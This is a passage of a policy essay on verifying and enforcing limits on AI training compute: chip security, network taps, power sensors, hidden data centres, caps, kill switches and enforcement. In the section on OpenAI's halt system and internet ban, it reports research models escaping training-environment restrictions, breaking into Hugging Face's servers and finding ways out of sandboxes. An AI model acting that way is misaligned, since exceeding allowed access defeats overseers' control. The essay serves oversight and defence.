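The weakness is that a developer might invent the transcript, and Shavit did not solve the problem of telling true transcripts from false ones. Researchers had already defeated the published methods for a simpler version of the problem. Inspectors would have some advantage, because the developer must commit to a transcript before knowing which tests they will run. Still, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists proof of training among the methods that need more research.

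Many of the chips sold before 2023 also lack the security features the scheme needs. Other chips do scientific work unrelated to AI, and Shavit knew of no easy way for a chip to distinguish this work from AI work. Until somebody finds one, owners would have to exempt some of their chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

### Six layers of verification

The six layers that Baker and colleagues propose draw on three kinds of evidence: the chips themselves, devices placed near them, and people.

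| Layer | What it observes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code, data and models a chip handles, in records the chip signs | Needs research, and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Needs research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals | Needs research, and secure computers for the analysis |
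| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Ready |
| Interviews with staff | What employees reveal under questioning | Ready |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and human sources | Already in use, but outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

The layers that are ready are also the ones whose effectiveness is hardest to estimate. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 to its Gemini models, so a frontier project would normally have many potential witnesses. But the Soviet weapons programme showed that having many witnesses does not guarantee that any of them will report a violation.

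**Security features in chips** could give the most exact evidence, because every other layer relies on inferring a chip's activity from outside. The UK's AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing confidential material. But the inspected company owns the chips and can keep them for years, and such features have a poor record against attacks. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

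With **network taps**, inspectors don't need to trust the company's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and computes hashes of everything that passes. The inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they pick some at random, and the company has to supply the matching data to a secure facility that checks it without showing it to them. The company can monitor the inspectors' cable to make sure it carries only hashes.

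However much traffic there is, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record if one in a thousand is false, but only a 0.3 per cent chance if one in a million is. The device is meant to stop results from leaving the building unnoticed, which works only if somebody makes sure there is no other way out. It cannot stop a forbidden job from running inside. Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, but they expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

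In Kimpson's test on one chip, **analogue sensors** performed very well at distinguishing training from a different kind of work. Measuring how much work a chip has done is harder. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested what inspectors could establish with a perfectly accurate power meter if the operator were trying to deceive them. In the worst case, they could not rule out hidden work larger than the machine's entire declared capacity. If they could also repeat the declared work and impose several other restrictions, hidden work could take up at most 5.9 per cent of capacity.

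The 5.9 per cent figure comes from measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips. If the same limit held for a year at a site with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it would leave room for about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly twice the Californian threshold. Power meters therefore seem most useful for confirming other evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes power monitoring as ready for use, along with cloud providers' records, trade data and physical inspection. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about sensors, presumably because they have in mind a government determined to cheat.

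### Finding hidden data centres

Inspectors cannot install any of these devices in a building they don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide hardware control into three tasks, which are keeping monitored chips within the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already at unmonitored sites. They expect the first two to remain technically possible, because in the worst case governments could cut the power to known sites or halt production at a handful of factories. They expect finding hidden chips to fail first.

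By one estimate, outsiders can find most sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw 10 megawatts, if nobody has deliberately hidden them. The main method is satellite imagery, and the most useful clue is cooling equipment that is unusually large for the size of the building. Smaller sites are harder to find because their equipment looks more ordinary and there are many more buildings to consider. Another estimate is that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

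Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis. A program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are too few to establish the detection limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites than public researchers can. An image may also show a data centre without showing what it is for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates satellite detection as feasible within a year but doubts that it could tell AI data centres from others.

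If operators deliberately conceal their sites, however, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. At the rate used earlier for an H100, a site of 10,000 would complete 10²⁶ operations in about nine and a half months, and a site of 100,000 in about 29 days. A hidden site in this range could therefore carry out the kind of training run the American laws cover.

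Counting chips provides a separate check. Of 20.2 million chips, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to their owners and attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million have a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Epoch AI has identified which buildings house the chips in only about 15 per cent of cases, though it was looking only for the largest sites. Further work would still leave a million or so chips unaccounted for, and 1 per cent of those would be enough for a site of 10,000.

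Those million chips probably belong to many owners with ordinary reasons for having them, so the figure is an upper bound on the size of the largest hidden site, not an estimate of it. The bound would also become less worrying over time if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, because anyone hiding a data centre would then have to use chips sold before the tracking began.

Some sites may be off limits to inspectors even if their locations are known. Barnett notes that governments may refuse to let rivals inspect military data centres, and may stockpile chips before an agreement takes effect. If monitoring is not trusted, governments could, as a last resort, switch chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm that they have no power. This would be very convincing evidence that the chips were not in use, but their owners would lose all the income from them.

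### Why the limit moves

A site too small to find is harmless only if it is also too small to train a dangerous model, and which size is too small depends on how efficient training is. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose developing a certain AI ability now takes 30,000 chips running for three months. If the number of chips needed falls threefold each year, it will be 10,000 after one year, which is about the smallest site that satellites reliably find, and 3,300 after two. If it falls sixtyfold each year, it will drop below 10,000 in a little over three months and reach about eight after two years. Hardware checks on a given ability might therefore remain useful for years or for only a few months, depending on which estimate is closer.

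Shavit replies that society may most need time to adapt to the newest abilities, and that the training runs that produce those will probably keep needing enormous numbers of chips. Baker and colleagues similarly doubt that anyone could indefinitely prevent a given ability from spreading. They see verification as a way to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities are widespread. This seems right, but it means that a rule about computation has to come with a plan for when that computation becomes cheap.

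### Checking a ban on research

Governments could try to slow the fall in the computing needed for training by restricting research on more efficient methods. Scher examines whether they could verify such restrictions. He cites Barnett's 2025 analysis of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half came from work that used fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ operations in total. Eight H100s could perform that many operations in under four days. Scher calls this amount of computing effectively undetectable, since he knows of no method that could find all such clusters.

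An idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one, and some of the most important innovations bring their full benefit only at large scale. To learn whether an idea will improve a frontier model, researchers therefore have to test it with many more chips, which makes the test easier to detect. A secret group that ran only small experiments could have promising ideas without knowing which ones would improve a frontier model.

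Scher lists 28 measures that could help, some of them not yet ready to use. At companies that declare themselves, AI systems could read all new code and tell inspectors only whether it contained forbidden research. Inspectors could work permanently on site, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They could also test a company's models for improvements that its permitted work does not explain, which might reveal research done elsewhere. Searches could supplement whistleblowers and intelligence agencies in finding undeclared projects. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to short-notice inspections of any facility in any member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this right.

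AI researchers may be easier to track than their experiments. Scher thinks that perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide could contribute to frontier AI, so a government that recruited many of the best for a secret project might struggle to hide their absence. Tracking researchers only helps while AI research still needs them. AI systems that can do the research are easy to copy and much harder to detect than people, though inspectors could monitor declared systems with fewer privacy objections.

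A research ban therefore looks fairly enforceable against large companies and anyone who needs to run large tests. It would do little to stop a few capable people with eight chips from having an idea, but it could delay proof that the idea works.

### Training spread over many sites

Hardware checks have appealed partly because training took place in a few large buildings. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes methods that need much less communication between chips, so a company can link distant data centres or volunteers can train a model together over the internet. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that a determined developer could use such methods to exceed the legal compute thresholds without any single large site. For 10²⁵ operations, the hardware would cost about three times as much as a conventional cluster, and costs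 rise sharply for larger runs.

Rahman's estimate comes from a simulation. The largest published decentralised training run used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly 200 times less than the Californian threshold, so the figures for frontier models are extrapolations. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that decentralised training has been growing about twentyfold a year and is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather a frontier amount of computing power this decade. That is reassuring about volunteers, but less so about a government or a rich company, which could buy the chips.

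Tripling the cost would deter most developers, but not one that expects to gain a trillion dollars. The extra hardware matters more because it gives investigators more to find. A chip register covers chips wherever they are, and a scattered operation needs more chips than a concentrated one, as well as technicians to visit its many sites. Rahman considers chip registers, whistleblowers, inspections and conventional intelligence work the most promising countermeasures, and limits on internet speed among the least promising.

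The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman, Scher and Barnett work, has changed its proposed treaty in response. Its draft required owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a limit of 1,280 gigabytes on the chips' total memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory restricts how large a model each site can handle. By MIRI's calculation, the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret training run and requires five times as many sites.

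MIRI now thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret. MIRI is more confident than the evidence justifies, because it assumes that governments would locate a very large percentage of existing chips when the treaty began. The chip counts show that nobody is close to doing that yet.

### Secrecy, cost and surveillance

Developers and governments have good reasons to keep inspectors out of their data centres, since an inspector from a rival country might steal a frontier model worth billions of dollars. Most of the schemes therefore avoid giving inspectors direct access to sensitive material. The company loads its data onto an isolated computer that both sides guard, and the computer runs agreed tests and releases only the results. Shavit suggests inspecting chips at a neutral site if a company will not admit inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted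 a comparable risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

This protection makes inspections less thorough, because inspectors who see only a pass or a fail depend on someone having thought of the right test in advance. Human inspectors who could see early results and follow up on anything odd would probably find more, but they would also learn more of the company's secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do this work, since their memories can be wiped afterwards. Both sides would then have to trust the AI system.

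The cost depends heavily on the method. Replacing insecure chips could cost $120 billion, while a few hundred inspectors and a network device built by a small team would cost very little by the industry's standards. Shavit expects running costs to grow with the amount of computing, and compares overheads of 1 per cent and 20 per cent. On a $1 billion training run, those overheads would be $10 million and $200 million. Companies would probably tolerate an overhead of $10 million but lobby hard against one of $200 million.

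The hardest objection to answer is about surveillance. A system that records what every large data centre does would give its operator a great deal of power, especially if it could also switch chips off. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to uses involving thousands of chips and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also decline to recommend better lie detectors for interviews, because governments could easily abuse them. Shavit's scheme exempts personal computers, and he considers policing them highly unacceptable.

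These limits are reasonable while dangerous training needs thousands of chips, but they become harder to maintain as that number falls. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s, worth about $400,000, is already low enough that a university department might reach it. Even at the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, two chips could do the same work within two years. Governments would then have to inspect far more people, or accept that hardware checks no longer covered that work.

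## Hard limits and how they are enforced

After an inspection, an audit or a check of chip records, somebody still has to judge whether a company did wrong. A hard limit removes much of that judgement by fixing a boundary in advance that can't be weighed against other considerations case by case. People use the term for three things: a prohibition without exceptions, a requirement to get approval before acting, and a mechanism that prevents or stops the act. The equivalents on the roads are a speed limit, a driving licence, and the device that keeps a lorry from going faster than 56 miles an hour.

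### Prohibition, approval and prevention

A prohibition without exceptions gives people less to argue about, and so fewer chances to make mistakes. Suppose a company's managers consider 30 requests a year for exceptions to a safety rule, and each request has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous and wrongly granted. The chance of at least one such mistake in a year is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45 per cent. If nobody can grant exceptions, the chance is zero, but the company also has to refuse all the harmless requests.

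In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. The permanent ban is absolute, but its boundary is vague because nobody can test whether a model surpasses human abilities before it is trained.

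The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter that more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026 and to enforce them robustly. The organisers' examples of what to prohibit include giving AI systems authority to launch nuclear weapons and building systems that nobody can immediately shut down. An inspector could at least test the second by ordering a shutdown and timing it. With a month left before the deadline, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was calling for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Somebody would have to turn that principle into specific rules before anyone could check compliance.

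Requiring approval before a training run shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer. Ordinarily, a regulator has to show that a run broke a rule, often after the harm has happened. When approval is required, the developer has to provide evidence of safety before starting, and an unapproved run is a violation even if it would have been harmless. An inspector who finds 30,000 chips in use then only has to check whether the work is on a list of approved runs.

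Approval depends on reliable evidence of a model's risks, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a high risk of misalignment. Common Dreams describes an essay by Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who think case-by-case regulation is bound to fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work with official approval. An approval rule also can't stop a developer from going ahead without permission unless somebody notices.

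A mechanism that prevents a violation does not depend on deterrence. A developer that expects to gain a trillion dollars, or to end up beyond the reach of the courts, may ignore any fine, but it cannot train a model on chips that have no power. The regulator doesn't have to guess what the developer hopes to gain, but it must ensure that the mechanism blocks every route to the violation and that the people who might commit the violation do not control the mechanism.

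### Safety margins and the proposed caps

If a limit is well below the dangerous level, inspectors have time to notice a breach before it becomes a catastrophe. Suppose training becomes dangerous at 10²⁶ operations. A run on 30,000 chips would pass a cap of 10²⁴ within a day but would need another 95 days to reach the dangerous level. Inspectors who visit monthly, recognise a breach 80 per cent of the time and need four days to stop it would have at least three visits in which to catch it, and at least a 99 per cent chance of stopping the run in time. If the cap were half the dangerous level, they would have 48 days and might get only one such visit, and if it were at the dangerous level, they would have no time.

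When a margin is measured in operations, a developer with more chips uses it up sooner. With 300,000 chips, this would take nine and a half days instead of 95. Some proposals therefore limit the speed of a computing cluster as well as the total size of a training run.

*How to Catch a GPU* compares the caps in four proposals for international agreements: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), and the draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI.

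| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | 10²² operations | More than 16 H100s only at monitored sites |
| *Toward a Global Regime* | 10²⁵ | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence above 10¹⁷ operations a second, ban above 10¹⁹ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence above 10¹⁸ operations a second, ban above 10²⁰ |

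The highest cap on training compute is a thousand times the lowest. California's threshold for a frontier model, 10²⁶ operations, lies between them, so a training run that is routine under one agreement could be a grave violation under another.

The speed limits matter because they affect how long a developer would need to reach a training cap. A cluster with a peak speed of 10¹⁹ operations a second is roughly 10,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would take about eight years to reach 10²⁷ operations. A developer with a single cluster that obeyed the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* would therefore be very unlikely to break the paper's training cap. Under *Keep the Future Human*, the largest permitted cluster could reach 10²⁷ operations in nine and a half months.

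The limit of 16 H100s works in a similar way. A cluster of that size would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, and about five years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. Reaching 10²⁴ in three months would take about 20 such clusters. If the dangerous level were 10²⁶, reaching it in the same time would take about 2,000. The world could therefore probably survive one hidden cluster.

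Scher and colleagues set their cap low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Under their agreement, people could keep using such models, but nobody could train another on that scale. They also expect models trained with 10²⁴ operations to become more capable as methods improve, so the safety margin may be smaller than it looks.

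Better methods also use up any margin. If the computation needed for a dangerous model falls threefold a year, a hundredfold margin lasts just over four years. If it falls sixtyfold a year, the upper end of the range Barnett cites, the margin lasts less than 14 months.

Changes to existing models need a separate limit, since most of the training is already done. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the MIRI draft would ban using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Planting a secret loyalty might take far fewer operations, so this limit would probably not prevent it.

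### Restricting and switching off chips

A written cap on training does not prevent violations by itself, so researchers have proposed ways to make chips enforce it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes limits on communication between chips as especially promising. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a very slow link to anything else. They could still answer users' questions, because text requires sending little data, but they could not efficiently join a large training run.

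Suppose the outside link carries one megabyte a second, enough for about 250,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second. But chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to it. For a model with a trillion parameters, a full set of updates at two bytes per parameter is 2 terabytes. Sending it once would take 23 days. If the updates were compressed a hundredfold, each exchange would still take more than five hours, and training can require thousands of exchanges.

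This limit needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to a company's code, but inspectors must be able to visit the chips. It would not prevent training on the 128 chips alone, which could complete 10²¹ operations in about five and a half hours. That may be plenty for a brief adjustment to an existing model.

A more ambitious proposal is to put a secure processor beside each chip. The processor could control which other chips that chip communicates with, and an enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, but they warned that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research. In 2026, *How to Catch a GPU* still described solutions for controlling monitored chips as unfinished.

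Petrie's 2024 proposal for "offline licensing" relies on **licences that expire**. Firmware (software built into the chip) would disable a chip unless it had an up-to-date licence from a regulator. The chip would stop when its licence ran out, without anyone having to detect a violation and send a stop order.

The length of the licence determines how much computing a developer could do after it stopped cooperating. With 30,000 chips and fresh 30-day licences, it could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is under California's threshold but 30 times the MIRI cap. To stay within the MIRI cap, the licences would have to last less than a day or expire after a fixed number of operations. Every lawful user would also depend on the regulator, so a delay in issuing licences could switch off a hospital's chips as well as a laboratory's.

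Congress is considering a more modest measure, the Chip Security Act. As introduced in 2025, it would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before a company could export them. Verification could reveal that a chip had gone somewhere forbidden, but would not by itself stop the chip from working. Amodei wants Congress to pass this bill and two others on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

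**Verified power-off**, the last resort, is the only one of these measures that needs no new technology. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that if governments gather chips into monitored sites, an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point. But at a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would lose $4.8 million for each day it was off.

### OpenAI's halt system

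Developers can also install an emergency shutdown themselves. The OpenAI run mentioned earlier shows why they might want one. In September 2026, a research model got round the internet restrictions on its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. The run continued for two and a half hours after a monitor flagged it. It did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have, so they eventually shut it down by hand, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

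In August, OpenAI said that staff should pause an activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary was false (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). If this rule covered the September run, as seems likely, people failed to follow it within about a month.

In November, OpenAI announced a mechanism called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works.

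1. A researcher who starts a job gets an ID for it from Control Room. If the job involves AI agents, it must also have an approved safety case.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the software that runs the model.
3. That software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, it sends the ID to Control Room, and the software refuses all further requests from that job.

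The model can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after the order, because the software stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero. It put the check in the software that runs the models because research code is scattered and changes often. If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses every request, so research stops rather than continuing unsupervised.

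The 35 seconds start only after a person or monitoring system decides to stop the job. OpenAI's August targets allowed 30 minutes to issue an alert and another 30 to rule out a false alarm, so a full response could still take an hour. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms.

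Control Room seems well designed for dealing with AI agents that misbehave, but it would do much less about dishonest managers. In the earlier case of unlogged use, an executive and an engineer ran their own copy of a model on eight chips. A copy running outside OpenAI's normal software would never send Control Room a permission request.

### The ban on internet access

In October, OpenAI also announced it would train frontier models without live internet access. Its agents instead practise in an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

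OpenAI had first tried a less strict approach. After its models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, it cut many of its research systems' connections but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. It then had AI agents look for weaknesses, and they found ways to get limited internet access through almost all the services it had kept, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. If a company keeps 12 connections and each has a 10 per cent chance of an undiscovered weakness, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 72 per cent. A company that judges each connection separately can therefore leave an unsafe one open even when most of its judgements are right.

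OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several barriers around each training job, including network controls that cut the entire cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out. This is a good way to test a limit because, as with planted violations in an audit, the testers don't have to wait for a real violation. The tests have already revealed ways out of the virtual machines that isolate agents, and OpenAI says it has fixed these flaws.

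OpenAI can also lift the ban at any time. It plans to keep it until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that OpenAI has not explained what those safeguards would be. If OpenAI put the ban in its published framework, breaking the ban would violate SB 53, but the company could still change the framework if it published a justification.

### Amodei's waiting period

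On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for legal limits on all frontier developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his proposals. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and regulators could block any training, release or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next frontier models, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait.

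Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. The comparison makes sense if AI systems build their successors very quickly. Suppose each generation takes 20 days to build, and work on it cannot start until the previous one is allowed to help. Without a wait, there would be about 18 generations a year. A 60-day wait would reduce that to between four and five, and a 90-day wait to about three. If each generation takes 120 days to build, a 60-day wait would only reduce the number from three to two.

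Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks the proposed periods are too short and would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. His concern is reasonable, since a 60-day wait by itself would allow up to six model generations a year. The exemption for safety work would also be hard to police, because an outsider would need detailed logs to tell safety research from work that makes the next model more capable.

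The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but doubts that its tests and audits would constrain AI companies. The leading companies already test their models, so the tests matter only if a bad result can stop a company from going ahead. Regulators with the power to block training could stop it, provided they were willing to use that power against a very valuable company.

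David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb its fixed costs but that the many businesses making small custom models cannot. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would be 4 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but less than 0.1 per cent for one with $30 billion. But Amodei would apply the rules only to frontier companies, so most of the businesses Sacks mentions would be exempt. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects even to this version, arguing that incumbents with many lawyers could write rules that keep newcomers out.

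The charge fits Anthropic's lobbying better than it fits the essay. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI says the company has supported only one federal bill, which would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. The essay asks for nearly the opposite. If Anthropic now supports a bill that grants the powers Amodei describes, including the power to stop Anthropic's own training runs, that would be fairly good evidence against Sacks's view.

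### Fixed rules or judgement

*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, gives the standard economic account of this choice and is cited by Schuett and colleagues. A rule costs more to write because lawmakers have to work out in advance what it requires, while a standard costs more to apply because companies and courts have to work out what it means in each case. Rules are therefore better for common conduct, and standards for conduct so rare or varied that writing a rule isn't worth the cost.

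Kaplow's argument depends on how common the regulated conduct is, not how common violations are, so it doesn't necessarily count against rules for rare catastrophes. Suppose a rule costs $10 million to write and $100 to apply to each job, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $5,000 to apply. For the 10,000 jobs the hypothetical company runs in a year, the rule costs $11 million and the standard $51 million. For 100 very large training runs, the rule costs about $10 million and the standard only $1.5 million. This suggests using fixed rules for ordinary jobs and individual approval for the few largest.

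A ban may still be better than individual approval if reviewers make too many mistakes. Suppose developers want to carry out 100 very large runs a year, each worth $100 million to society. Banning them all would cost $10 billion. If one of the runs would cause $1 trillion of harm, approval is better than the ban only if reviewers would miss that run less than 1 per cent of the time. Human auditors in the sabotage experiment missed 73.5 per cent of planted problems. But if there is only a 1 per cent chance that any of the year's runs is dangerous, the expected harm with no limit is $10 billion, the same as the cost of the ban, and even mediocre reviewers would be better than a ban. Much of the disagreement about hard limits is about this probability, which nobody knows.

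Schuett and colleagues prefer to start with principles, partly because they assume that developers are best placed to invent better safety practices and that regulators are better at assessing those practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that more rules might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong, and that some requirements could be made rules now. The close oversight they rely on may never reveal a covert violation, which is a reason to adopt a few hard limits now and leave the rest to principles.

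### Limits that age and measure the wrong thing

A limit has to be set on something measurable, which may not track the danger. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software, and that their abilities depend increasingly on this software and on the computing power used to run them. A developer could therefore build a dangerous system from models that each fall below a cap on training computation. Carnegie Endowment also warns that rules based on training computation may quickly go out of date.

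LawAI (2025), like Schuett and colleagues, regards compute thresholds as a first filter and recommends combining them with tools such as exemptions and tests of what models can do. Amodei would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety, rather than cap computation, though he proposes no figures in his essay. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have suggested limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

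A model's abilities are closer to what people fear than the amount of computation used to train it, but regulators can measure abilities only once there is a model to test, and the tests may miss something. Regulators can count the operations in a training run both before and during the run. It seems sensible to use computation to decide which runs need approval and abilities to decide whether those runs may continue.

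Keeping a cap up to date is harder. If training became three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 10²⁴ after about four to keep covering the same abilities. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, governments could change the thresholds after an agreement took effect. Each change would give companies another chance to lobby, so it would be better to put the reductions in the original law and require a vote to stop them. Even then, each reduction would make the cap harder to enforce.

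### Who holds the switch

A government that can stop any training run could use that power against a company whose owner supports the opposition, or refuse permission to everyone except a favoured developer. Le Pogam complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who would control the kill switch. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think it would create fewer than the current course. Its governing council would start with two members, the United States and China, and stay small so that it could act quickly.

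The usual reply is to require approval from several parties. Suppose five people hold keys, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being willing to misuse theirs and a 90 per cent chance of being reachable within an hour in an emergency.

| Keys needed to act | Chance that enough holders would misuse them | Chance that enough are reachable within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | over 99.9% |
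| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 5 of 5 | under 0.0001% | 59% |

Requiring three keys looks like a good compromise for most decisions, but stopping a run should take fewer keys than permitting one, because a mistaken stop costs money and a mistaken permission could do irreversible harm. Any one keyholder could therefore be allowed to stop a run for 72 hours, with the agreement of two others needed to extend the stop. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion a year, a mistaken 72-hour stop would cost at most about $250 million in sales. Raising a cap or exempting a developer could require all five keys, since neither is likely to be urgent.

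These figures apply only if the key holders act independently. If one president could dismiss all five, the chance of misuse would depend mostly on that president, and requiring more keys would barely reduce it. So at least some of the holders would have to answer to a court, a legislature or another government.

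## What happens after a violation is found

In January 1961, when the debate over a nuclear test ban was mostly about how to detect secret tests, the strategist Fred Iklé asked what anyone would do after detecting one. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, quotes his warning that even a very good inspection system won't deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". An AI developer could absorb a $1 million fine easily, circumvent a rule by arguing that research is exempt, or discourage a foreign regulator by getting its own government to threaten retaliation.

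Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection deters only violators who expect the consequences to outweigh the gains. An inspectorate that detects 90 per cent of violations but penalises a fifth of those it detects penalises 18 per cent overall. One that detects half and penalises four-fifths of those penalises 40 per cent, so it is the better deterrent.

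Iklé also distinguished responses that restore the earlier situation from responses that punish. For an AI developer, restoration might mean deleting a forbidden model. Deletion is worth doing for safety but deters little, because a developer that breaks the rule keeps the model if it isn't caught and ends up roughly where compliance would have left it if it is. Iklé described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punishment deters more but also hurts the punisher, which in his example had to pay for more weapons and risk an arms race. A government that shut down a large developer would lose tax revenue and perhaps the models its own offices use.

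### Acting on uncertain evidence

Officials may also hesitate because the evidence is ambiguous. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 99 per cent of forbidden jobs and 1 per cent of lawful ones, so a company with one forbidden job among 10,000 would get about 101 flags. The flags look much the same to an inspector, and the company can offer an innocent explanation for any of them, such as a mislabelled job or an engineer who forgot to request approval.

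Arms control has had many disputes of this kind. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Many US allies were not persuaded and concluded that they could not trust American evidence. He adds that some governments must find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join in punishing anyone. Regulators who don't want to confront a large employer could also argue about the evidence instead of acting.

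Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings.

1. Inspectors ask for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts like those that some arms treaties have set up.
2. They investigate the suspicious site or team more closely, with more samples and interviews.
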